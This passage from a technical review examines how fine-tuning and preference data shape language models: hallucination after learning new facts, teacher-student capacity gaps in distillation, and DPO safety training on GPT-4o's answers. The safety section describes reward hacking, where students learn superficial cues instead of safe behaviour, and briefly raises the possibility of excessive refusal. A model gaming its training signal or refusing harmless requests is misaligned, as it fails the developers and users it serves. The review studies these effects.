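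*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* reports that training on unknown facts also damaged a model's recall of facts it did know. The researchers put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of worked examples, recording the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared (36% of the questions), and as highly known if the most likely answer was right all ten times (24%). They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts.

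The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and then declined as it memorized the rest. When trained only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly at its peak, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. In a linear fit across all runs, fitting a training set made up entirely of known facts adds about 7 points to accuracy, and fitting one made up entirely of unknown facts subtracts about 8. A similar but smaller effect appeared on types of question absent from the training data.

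### A better-informed answer as the chosen response

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied the question with preference pairs in *FLAME*. They wanted Llama-2 7B to write more accurate biographies, and an obvious source of better ones was the same model with a search tool that supplied relevant documents. They measured accuracy by FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that Wikipedia supports. The table gives the results for 183 people, including the number of correct and wrong claims per biography.

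| Training | Target or chosen response | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT | Model's own | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT | Written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | Model's own, higher-scoring | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO | Written with retrieval, preferred to the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The retrieval-backed biographies scored 55.4, far above anything the model wrote unaided, yet training on them made the model less accurate. The difference from training on its own text was about 2 points with SFT and 18 points with DPO.

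The claim counts suggest why DPO did so much more harm. The retrieval-backed biographies contained about 34 claims each, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 36, but the DPO model wrote about 48. One would expect this if DPO exaggerates the differences between the two sources of text. The student could learn to write more like a model with retrieved documents, but it had no documents to draw facts from.

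The two DPO runs also differ in how Lin and colleagues chose the winning responses. In one run, they ranked the model's own samples by FActScore, the measure they later used for evaluation, while in the other they chose retrieval-backed text because of its source. They did not check which facts in that text the student could recall, so unfamiliar wording may account for part of the fall.

Preference training can also add errors when a model learns only from its own answers. In a larger experiment, Lin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-2 70B on its own answers, which the model itself had scored for how well they followed instructions. Correct claims per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, and wrong ones from 26.8 to 35.0. They attribute this to a reward that favours long, detailed answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) gives a similar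 explanation for newer models, that ordinary preference training rewards fluent and confident text whether or not it is true. In that paper's experiments, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8% and that of Gemma-2-9B from 7.2% to 9.2%.

### Overfitting, or something about the facts

In the PaLM experiments, long training did harm mainly because it gave the model time to memorize facts it did not know. Fifty epochs is far more than most developers use, so the researchers tested whether overfitting alone could explain the damage by training only on the known examples. Accuracy then barely fell between its peak and the fiftieth epoch. With early stopping, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference.

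Stopping early may not always be enough. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies with details such as birth year and university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of these biographies by further pre-training, so they could control which facts were known, and then fine-tuned it, as standard for three epochs. When every training fact of one kind, such as the subject a person had studied, was unknown, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. It fell much less when some known facts of the same kind stayed in the data. Adding a small amount of known facts late in training restored much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the model had lost access to the old facts more than it had erased them.

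Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, question whether a habit of guessing explains the loss of known facts at all. They taught models the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. At the largest scale, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak with the invented names but by at most 4 with the codes. Both datasets train the model to assert facts it could not have known, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents similarly.

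The experiment is less decisive against Kang and colleagues' account. A model can easily distinguish codes from place names, so it may learn to guess only about codes. The test questions also covered only facts the model had learned well, whereas Kang and colleagues studied what a model outputs when it has nothing to recall. Both mechanisms can operate together, with interference damaging old facts and the model guessing blindly where it has no fact to recall.

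Interference seems to be avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty.

### Newer models and preference pairs

The effect persists in newer models. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the original result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found it in Qwen 3 4B with ordinary instruction data. Becker and colleagues split each training answer into separate claims and, before fine-tuning the model, asked it five questions about each claim to test whether it could recall the claim consistently. They then built training sets with different shares of known claims but the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. In the table, WildHalu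 is a test on 500 varied topics, and the biographies are of 500 people.

| Known share of factual claims in training | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Raising the share of known claims from zero to half made no difference, whereas in the PaLM experiments the harm grew steadily with the share of unknown examples. Much of the gain at 100% came from refusals. All three sets contained the same number of refusals, so the difference fits the blind guess. In the first set, refusals were the main response to questions beyond the model's knowledge, while the other sets also contained confident claims in response to such questions. The first model also covered less, making 2,679 supported claims across all biographies, compared with 4,268 for the second.

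Training a model on its own answers does not reliably prevent false claims. When Becker and colleagues applied the *FLAME* recipe for SFT to Qwen 3 4B, 73.0% of the model's claims on WildHalu were supported, compared with 76.6% after training on the human answers. The model's own answers contained false claims, and the recipe trained it on those too.

Researchers have studied preference pairs less. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) proposes having GPT-4V correct the student's own descriptions of images with as few changes as possible. The right answer is visible in the image, so a correction can teach the student to look more closely. Correcting a birth year the student doesn't know can't teach this, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

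None of these follow-ups repeats Lin and colleagues' comparison of chosen responses, but Becker and colleagues' measurements of Olmo 3 7B show that better-informed chosen responses need not increase hallucination. Olmo's preference data included the strong-over-weak pairs from a large and a tiny Qwen 3 model. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% in biographies and fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%, on WildHalu. The number of refused biographies rose from 9 to 200, but the total number of supported claims also rose. One possible reason is that the large model declined some questions on which the tiny one invented an answer, so the pairs taught the student to decline. The retrieval-backed biographies in *FLAME* would rarely have taught that, because the search tool had supplied the facts.

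## Teachers that are too strong, and intermediate teachers, in distillation

The strongest teacher often doesn't produce the best student, even when its written-out reasoning gives the student steps to practise. Researchers first described this capacity gap in image classifiers, where the teacher supplied probabilities instead of text.

An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and in classic distillation the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct label. If the teacher gives a picture 90% for truck, 9% for car and 1% for horse, the student also learns that this truck looks more like a car than a horse. A confident teacher's small probabilities have little influence on training, so developers usually flatten them by dividing the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. At τ = 4 the three probabilities become 53%, 30% and 17%.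 The student then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\, H(y, p_s) + \lambda\, \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_s^{(\tau)}\big),$$

where H is the usual loss on the correct label y, p_t and p_s are the probabilities of teacher and student, the superscript marks the flattened versions, and λ sets how much the teacher counts.

With language models, distillation usually means SFT on text that the teacher generated. Companies often withhold their models' full probabilities, and models from different families split text into different tokens, which makes the probabilities hard to match. Text contains less information than the full probabilities, since the student gets only the one token that the teacher generated at each position. On problems with known answers, developers usually keep only the responses that reach the correct answer.

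### The first evidence, from image classifiers

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained the same small network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with each of three teachers of increasing size. As the teachers got larger, their error rates fell from 30.2% to 26.7% to 23.9%, but the students' rose slightly, from 30.6% to 30.8% to 31.0%. On a set of smaller images, the student disagreed with its teacher most often when the teacher was largest. Cho and Hariharan concluded that a small network lacks the capacity to copy a large one.

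When a teacher is too strong for its student, *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the teacher to train a medium-sized network, the teacher assistant, which then trains the student. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a student with two convolutional layers reached 70.16% accuracy without a teacher, 72.57% with a ten-layer teacher, and 73.51% with a four-layer assistant between the two.

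The intermediate teacher added less than one point of test accuracy over direct distillation in all five of their comparisons. Each figure is the best of 120 trials with different training settings, so differences this small may partly reflect tuning. When Cho and Hariharan distilled a large network into a medium one and then into a small one, the result was almost the same as without the middle step. They got better students by stopping the large teacher's training early.

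Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two reasons why a larger teacher might harm the student. It is harder to copy, and it is more certain of its answers, so its probabilities give less information about the wrong labels. The second reason can't apply to a student trained only on the teacher's text, without its probabilities. Separate experiments were needed to test whether the first applies to language models.

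### Small students and long reasoning

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. One experiment compared long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, which tries several approaches and checks its work, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another compared a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each experiment used only problems that both of its teachers had solved. The table gives each student's average score on five maths benchmarks.

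| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
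| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. The evidence about teacher size is weaker. The large teacher was worse only for the three smallest students, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B most of the difference comes from a benchmark of 40 problems. The student solved seven of them after training with the small teacher and two after training with the large one. With teachers from the Gemma and Llama families, students this small never scored more than two points lower with the large teacher. The effect of trace length also appears on a much larger benchmark. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 10.7 points lower with long traces than with short ones.

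The results depend on more than model size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is the same size as Qwen2.5-1.5B but specialized in mathematics, lost much less from long traces and gained more from the large teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that small general models know too little mathematics to follow a strong teacher. But specialized training also makes mathematical writing more familiar to a model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of familiar wording.

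To see what changed in the students' output, they also took text from a fine-tuned student and checked how the original model would have ranked each token. The tokens whose rank had changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This resembles the imitation of ChatGPT's style in 2023, though a model that has learned to write "wait" may also have learned to check its work.

To fix this, they mixed one hard trace with every four easy ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of long and short traces, compared with 43.4 on short ones alone and 40.3 on long ones alone. It scored 45.8 on a mixture of large-teacher and small-teacher solutions, about six points more than on either teacher's solutions alone. After training on long traces, the student wrote an average of 3,385 tokens per answer and sometimes repeated itself without stopping. It averaged 576 tokens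 after training on short traces and 1,249 after training on the mixture.

### Comparing the students with their untrained selves

These scores don't show how well the students performed before distillation. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the Qwen experiments with the published data and code and compared the students' performance before and after distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, and a teacher that seemed better for a small student had often only reduced its performance by less.

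A simpler possible explanation for the gain from mixing is batch size. The mixed runs used batches ten times as large for the same number of passes through the data, so they updated the model a tenth as often. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave every method the larger batches, the large teacher's solutions alone did as well as the mixture or better. They ran this check on Qwen2.5-7B, and the published gains were for 3B models, so mixing may still help smaller students, but the original comparison can't separate its effect from that of batch size.

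To study cases where distillation is useful, they used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap. They kept 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, and trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each student received all of its teacher's correct answers, as it would in practice, including those to problems the other teacher got wrong.

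Kajitsuka and colleagues count a task as showing a capacity gap only if the weaker teacher produces the better student at the smallest student sizes and this advantage shrinks or reverses as students grow. They found this pattern on eight of the eleven tasks where distillation reliably helped when they compared large and small teachers, but on only two of ten when they compared long and short traces. The researchers conclude that the gap exists but doesn't consistently dominate.

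The averages over all 15 tasks, calculated from their published scores, make the difference between the two comparisons clearer:

| Student | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-trace teacher | Long-trace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The smaller teacher was better for the smallest student and worse for all the others, as expected from a capacity gap. The long-trace teacher was slightly better at every student size. Trace length had mattered more than teacher size on maths, but it probably mattered less here because the "long" traces for these tasks were not very long. The 0.5B student wrote about 450 tokens per answer after training on them and 300 after training on the short ones, a far smaller difference than on the maths problems. If so, small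 students have trouble with traces of several thousand tokens rather than with the reasoning style itself.

Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no stable capacity gap. But they chose tasks where the first run had shown no gap or little benefit from distillation, so the repeat runs don't test the eight positive cases.

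### When a much better teacher wins

Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend using the stronger teacher if distillation helps at all and the candidate teachers differ substantially. The clearest case is a task in which the model must supply the missing closing brackets in a sequence. When shown a few examples, the 72B teacher solved 61% of these problems and the 14B teacher solved 32%. Over three seeds, the 1.5B student averaged 49.7% with the stronger teacher and 13.0% with the weaker one. The 0.5B student also did better with the stronger teacher, by about six points.

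This advantage came mostly from the amount of data. The stronger teacher had solved 90 of the training problems and the weaker one 49. When the researchers used only the 44 problems that both had solved, the average difference between their students fell from 18.5 points to 3.3. Sorting words into alphabetical order, the other task on which the teachers differed widely, gave a similar result. A stronger teacher is therefore useful because it solves more of the training problems. These results give little evidence that its solution to a given problem teaches more than a weaker teacher's correct solution.

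A weak teacher can help a stronger student. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained students of 7 to 32 billion parameters on solutions from teachers that were mostly smaller. Only some of the teachers had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems, and these wrote long chains of reasoning. One student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 60.2% of the test problems from MATH before this training. It solved 71.2% after learning from a 1.5B teacher with reinforcement learning, which itself solved only 59.0%, and 67.2% after learning from a 32B teacher without it.

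The same student also improved when it trained only on the 1.5B teacher's incorrect solutions. Its average score over five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, compared with 50.8% when it trained only on the correct ones. Part of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The untrained student scored 14.1% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice benchmark where random guessing would score about 25%, so it must have lost many points by failing to give its answers in the expected form.

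Most of these students were larger than their teachers, so the experiment shows that a student can gain a lot from text whose content is no better than its own, but not whether a teacher can be too strong for a small student. A 7B model that learns to reason at length from a 1.5B model presumably had most of the necessary mathematics already. Increasing the teacher's size beyond 7B added little. On MATH, the 32B student's score improved by 11.4% when the reasoning teacher grew from 1.5B to 7B, and by another 0.4% when it grew to 32B.

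### Choosing traces by their likelihood under the student

If the fit between text and student matters more than the teacher's strength, one can select responses for fit. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) proposes collecting several responses to each instruction and keeping the one to which the student gives the highest probability. Scoring each response requires only one pass through the student and no training. In the paper's experiments, training on low-probability responses to the same instructions reduced performance.

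Always taking the most probable response favours text from which the student has little left to learn. Yang and colleagues showed this for Qwen-2.5-7B, which learned most from traces of moderate surprisal. They therefore propose dividing the sum of the ranks of all tokens in a trace by the sum of their surprisals. For example, a token with a probability of 10% has a surprisal of 2.3. If it is the student's second choice, its ratio is 0.9, and if it is the ninth, 3.9. A low ratio marks text that the student would rarely write but that is close to something it might have written. Across eleven teachers and five students, the ratio was a good predictor of the students' scores after training, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 over the five students. Using it to pick one trace per problem worked better than other selection methods for all five students.

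A trace can also be easy to predict on average and still contain one step that the student would never take. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, look for that step. They sample several answers from the student and give a wrong one to the teacher, which keeps the correct beginning and writes several continuations. They then select the continuation that reaches the right answer and whose first eight sentences have the highest average log-probability under the student. They ignore later sentences because any continuation becomes easier to predict once it is past the error.

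Students trained on these selections had the highest average accuracy across five maths benchmarks among the methods compared, with both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The method also adapts the teacher's instructions to the kind of error, so this result alone can't show how much the selection contributed. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) similarly has the teacher repair the student's draft reasoning, using supplied documents as evidence. In both cases the text stays closer to what the student would write because it starts from what the student wrote.

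### Capacity, knowledge or wording

A student may do badly because it can't reproduce the teacher's output, or because reproducing that output doesn't help with the task. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a mathematical model of distillation that separates these two causes. The true task includes a factor that the teacher can't represent. When they strengthen this factor, the student's training and its error in copying the teacher stay exactly the same, but its error on the task grows. Finding the cause therefore requires measuring both errors. Cho and Hariharan measured both for image classifiers, but the language-model experiments mostly report only how well students solve problems.

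Lack of capacity remains a plausible cause for the smallest students. The 0.5B model did worse with the larger teacher on maths and on average across the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, while the larger students did better with that teacher on BIG-Bench Hard. Above about 3 billion parameters, the evidence favours unfamiliar text. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B solved 88.3% of the benchmark problems but was among the three worst teachers for every student, including one with 14 billion parameters. That student scored 66.7% after training on GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 74.6% after training on those of Qwen-3-8B, a weaker teacher from the student's own family.

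Qwen-2.5-7B scored 4.7 points lower when taught by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, than when taught by Qwen-3-8B. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much weaker student of similar size, scored 1.6 points higher with R1. If capacity were the main obstacle, the weaker student should have had more trouble with R1. It is more likely that Qwen students find text from other Qwen models easier to learn.

Missing knowledge is the hardest cause to isolate. The best evidence for it comes from the maths-specialized model, but that model differed from its general counterpart in familiarity as well as knowledge. Excessive training also adds to the problem. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that students trained with fewer updates lost less of their original ability, whichever teacher wrote the text.

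The case for intermediate teachers is therefore modest. In image classification the gain was under one point, and one of the two early studies found none. The language-model experiments above compare teachers of different sizes, and a mid-sized teacher often does as well as a very large one at lower cost. None of them trains an assistant on a strong teacher's output and then uses that assistant to teach the student. A developer choosing between teachers would learn more by training the student on a small sample of each teacher's output, and comparing the results with the untrained student, than by looking at the teachers' sizes.

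### From imitation to preference pairs

Comparing results with the untrained student and giving each teacher the same number of examples and updates also matter in preference training. But SFT only trains the student to imitate, while a preference pair also contains a contrast between two responses, which changes what the student learns from a strong teacher.

SFT keeps raising the probability of every token in a trace until the student predicts it well. DPO nearly stops once the margin between the chosen and rejected responses is large, and for long traces this takes only a tiny shift per token. A student that needs thousands of examples to learn a new way of reasoning by SFT is unlikely to learn it from such a small change. For the same reason, DPO should avoid some of the damage that Kajitsuka and colleagues found, unless a few tokens of style account for most of the shift.

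A pair also teaches mainly the difference between its two responses. If both reason step by step, much of the push towards step-by-step reasoning cancels out. The wrong solutions that Yuan, Xiao and colleagues found useful helped because they were examples of long reasoning, and that benefit might be lost in a pair. As rejected responses, they would train the student away from that reasoning as well as from the errors, unless the chosen responses reasoned in the same way.

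Selecting text by its likelihood carries a risk in preference pairs that it doesn't carry in SFT. If the student wrote the rejected response, a chosen response close to what the student would write is likely to resemble it. Razin and colleagues found the strongest likelihood displacement in pairs with similar responses. The response that is easiest to learn through SFT may therefore lose probability under DPO, while a less familiar one gains it.

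## Safety training on GPT-4o's answers

A 7-billion-parameter model needs no special knowledge or skill to refuse a harmful request. If it learns little from a much stronger model's refusals, the cause is more likely to be their wording or how developers build the preference pairs than a lack of ability. In *More is Less*, for example, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that student models trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own still gave harmful answers to more than half of the test requests. The same models did far better when trained only on their own answers.

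### Six students and seven kinds of pairs

Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first used SFT on 50,000 samples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between model responses to safety-related prompts. They then trained the models with DPO for three epochs on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, with β set to 0.1. The runs differed only in the response pairs used for each prompt.

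In three kinds of pairs, the label depended only on who wrote the response. The rejected response was always the student's own, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger model such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, or the original dataset, where people had preferred it to an alternative.

In three other kinds, a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project picked the best and the worst of several responses to each prompt. The responses came from the student alone, from all six students, or from the six students plus GPT-4o and four larger models. The seventh kind, a baseline, kept SafeRLHF's original pairs and human labels.

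The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The requests were the first 100 in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Student | GPT-4o's answers over the student's own | Student's own answers, ranked by the reward model |
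|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.29 |

With 100 requests, a rate near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.1 at 95% confidence, so chance can't explain gaps of 0.37 to 0.49. For all six models, the students' own answers gave a lower rate than any other training data, including the human-labelled pairs. The two mixed pools did better than the pairs labelled by author and sometimes came close to the students' own answers. Wang and colleagues also found the advantage of own answers in models with 13 and 14 billion parameters and on prompts from a second safety dataset.

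Llama-3.1-8B's rate before DPO was also 0.56, so training on the GPT-4o pairs had not changed its safety. One round of training on its own answers cut the rate to 0.16. Two more rounds, each on new answers from the updated model, cut it to 0.09 and then 0.05.

An answer can be rated 5 without being useful. When asked for a program that exploits security flaws, three of the trained models only described in general terms what such a program should do, and GPT-4o rated each answer a 5. The attack success rate therefore measures failure to refuse more than practical help with causing harm. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models also refused harmless requests, so excessive caution may partly explain the low attack success rates of the students trained on their own answers. A judge's bias toward text like its own can't explain the result, because that bias would have favoured the students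 trained on GPT-4o's answers.

### General benchmarks

To see whether the problem was specific to safety, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and tested the resulting models on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. Each student's average scores under the different methods were within two percentage points of each other.

In some of these averages, gains on one benchmark offset losses on another. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after training on GPT-4o's answers and 39% after training on its own. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 37% with GPT-4o's answers and 43% with its own. All six students did better on TruthfulQA with GPT-4o's answers than with their own, by 4 to 11 points. The benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so a change in how a model writes has little effect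 on its score. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that the pairs do harm only in safety training.

### Pairs that a simple classifier can sort

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to reward hacking, meaning that training raises the reward implied by DPO without producing the behaviour the developers wanted. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there with the GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly and remained fairly high with the student's own answers. The rapid drop suggests that the student had found an easy way to tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones. In long responses, even a slight shift of style can make the loss small.

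A linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of a text's features, was trained to guess whether a response was chosen or rejected, as a measure of how easy the two are to tell apart. On the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. Groups that such a classifier can separate are called linearly separable. On the student's own answers, the two groups' scores overlapped much more.

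Across all six students and the different kinds of pairs, the attack success rate was lowest where the classifier did moderately well at separating the responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that when responses are almost perfectly separable, a student can learn superficial differences, while responses that are hard to separate may differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels.

However, high separability doesn't prove that a student has learned something superficial. If every chosen response refused and every rejected one complied, a classifier could sort them by whether they refused, and refusing is what safety training is supposed to teach. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of separability, because the kinds of pairs differ in who wrote and labelled them too. Since the students' own answers worked best, their level of separability would look ideal even if something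 else explained their success.

Two further experiments bear on whether the data alone are at fault. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the GPT-4o pairs with ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9 and two learning rates. The attack success rate stayed between 0.53 and 0.57, and they concluded that the problem comes from the data. The policy has to move ten times as far to reach a given margin at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1, so ending training too early probably doesn't fully explain the result.

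In the second experiment, they replaced DPO with IPO, a related method whose loss pulls the difference between Δ_c and Δ_r towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a larger difference. Training on GPT-4o pairs with IPO gave an attack success rate of 0.19, far below the DPO results in the table. Training on the student's own answers still worked better, but the result suggests the harm depends on the loss as well as the data.

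### Controls for length, format and relevance

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the superficial difference that the students had learned. They used the pairs in which a human-chosen response from the dataset was preferred to the student's own, and removed one difference between the two responses at a time. The original pairs gave an attack success rate of 0.51.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
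|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Equal average length | 0.49 |
| Formatting marks removed | 0.60 |
| Equal relevance to the prompt | 0.53 |

On safety prompts, the students' own responses were longer on average than the dataset's, which reverses the usual pattern of the chosen response being longer. The students' responses also contained stray speaker labels, placeholders and list marks. For the last control, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how closely each response addressed its prompt and kept only pairs with equal ratings. None of the three changes had a reliably detectable effect with 100 test requests.

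The controls make it unlikely that any one of these features caused the problem alone. But each control left the other two features in place, along with differences in vocabulary and stock openings, and the two responses in a given pair could still differ in length even when average lengths were equal. Wang and colleagues also did not report whether the classifier sorted the pairs less accurately after each change. None of the controls used GPT-4o's answers, so the students could have learned something else from those answers.

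### When the author gives away the label

The human-chosen responses did about as badly as GPT-4o's, although they came from weaker models descended from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of Llama. The students had also trained on samples from the same dataset during SFT, so the style should have been familiar. This suggests that the damage comes less from the teacher's strength than from a confound between source and label, where a response's source is enough to tell whether it was chosen.

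Wang and colleagues' results on toxicity support this explanation less well. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and had GPT-4o rate the toxicity of Llama's output from 1 to 5.

| Pairs | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o over own | 2.17 |
| Larger model over own | 2.13 |
| Pool of eleven models, ranked | 2.00 |
| Human-labelled | 1.88 |
| Human-chosen over own | 1.87 |
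| Pool of six students, ranked | 1.85 |
| Own, ranked | 1.74 |

The three datasets that contain text from GPT-4o or the larger models have the three highest values. By contrast, the human-chosen responses did no worse than the human-labelled pairs, even though the student wrote every rejected response. The differences are small, but a stronger author seems to matter on this measure.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied the confound directly. They consider a feature f that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, and ask how often one could identify the chosen response from that feature alone, guessing when both responses have it or both lack it. If one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, independently of each other, the answer is

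$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,p_f(\theta_c) - p_f(\theta_r)\,\big|,$$

where p_f(θ_c) and p_f(θ_r) are the shares of responses with the feature from the model on the chosen side and the model on the rejected side. A phrase that occurs in 60% of one model's answers and 3% of the other's identifies the chosen response 78.5% of the time. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce this figure. The overall figure can also understate the problem, because a model might use headings more than its counterpart in maths and less in programming. The two gaps then cancel in the average, but a student can still learn each of them separately.

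When a judge picks the better response from a pool of models, each model sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. A feature typical of one model's writing then no longer predicts which response was chosen, unless it tends to occur in better answers. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which training on ranked pools led to lower attack success rates than training on pairs labelled by which model wrote each response.

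Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from a judge. They replaced the responses with those of two models from one family and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. Training on the original data raised OLMo-2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the replacements lowered it by 0.1, averaged over several pairs of models. Despite the worse benchmark results, the students learned during training to rank the replacement pairs correctly much more often than the original ones.

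On maths problems, a classifier that used only formatting features, without length, could often tell which of the two models wrote a response. It scored a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo models, and 100% of the time for another pair of models. Training on the OLMo pairs also gave poor results even though the two models' answers were nearly equal in length, so a length difference was not necessary for the harm.

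Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models without a judge, labelling each pair by the two models' general ranking on benchmarks. The average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B. A third student gained a little, while Mistral-7B did not improve. All these results were well below those with the judge's labels. Using responses from a greater variety of models therefore removes part of the problem, and labels based on the responses themselves probably account for much of the remaining difference.

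These experiments measured maths, programming, instruction following and factual accuracy, so the confound probably does harm outside safety training too. They differ from Wang and colleagues' case because the student wrote neither response.

### Safe answers on the rejected side

Another weakness of Wang and colleagues' unranked pairs is that a response is labeled "rejected" simply because the student wrote it, even if it is a good refusal. Suppose GPT-4o refuses every harmful request in the data and the student refuses 44% of them. Then 44% of the pairs contrast two refusals, and the student can learn only GPT-4o's wording from them. Training on these pairs makes the student's own refusals less likely and can shift some of their probability to compliant answers.

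The remaining 56% of the pairs instead make compliance less likely. At the start of training, the updates that lower the probability of a student's own samples cancel on average, so a net loss of safe answers could develop only later, as the pairs' weights diverge. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate did not change, which is consistent with this and shows no net loss of refusals, though new refusals could have replaced some that were lost.

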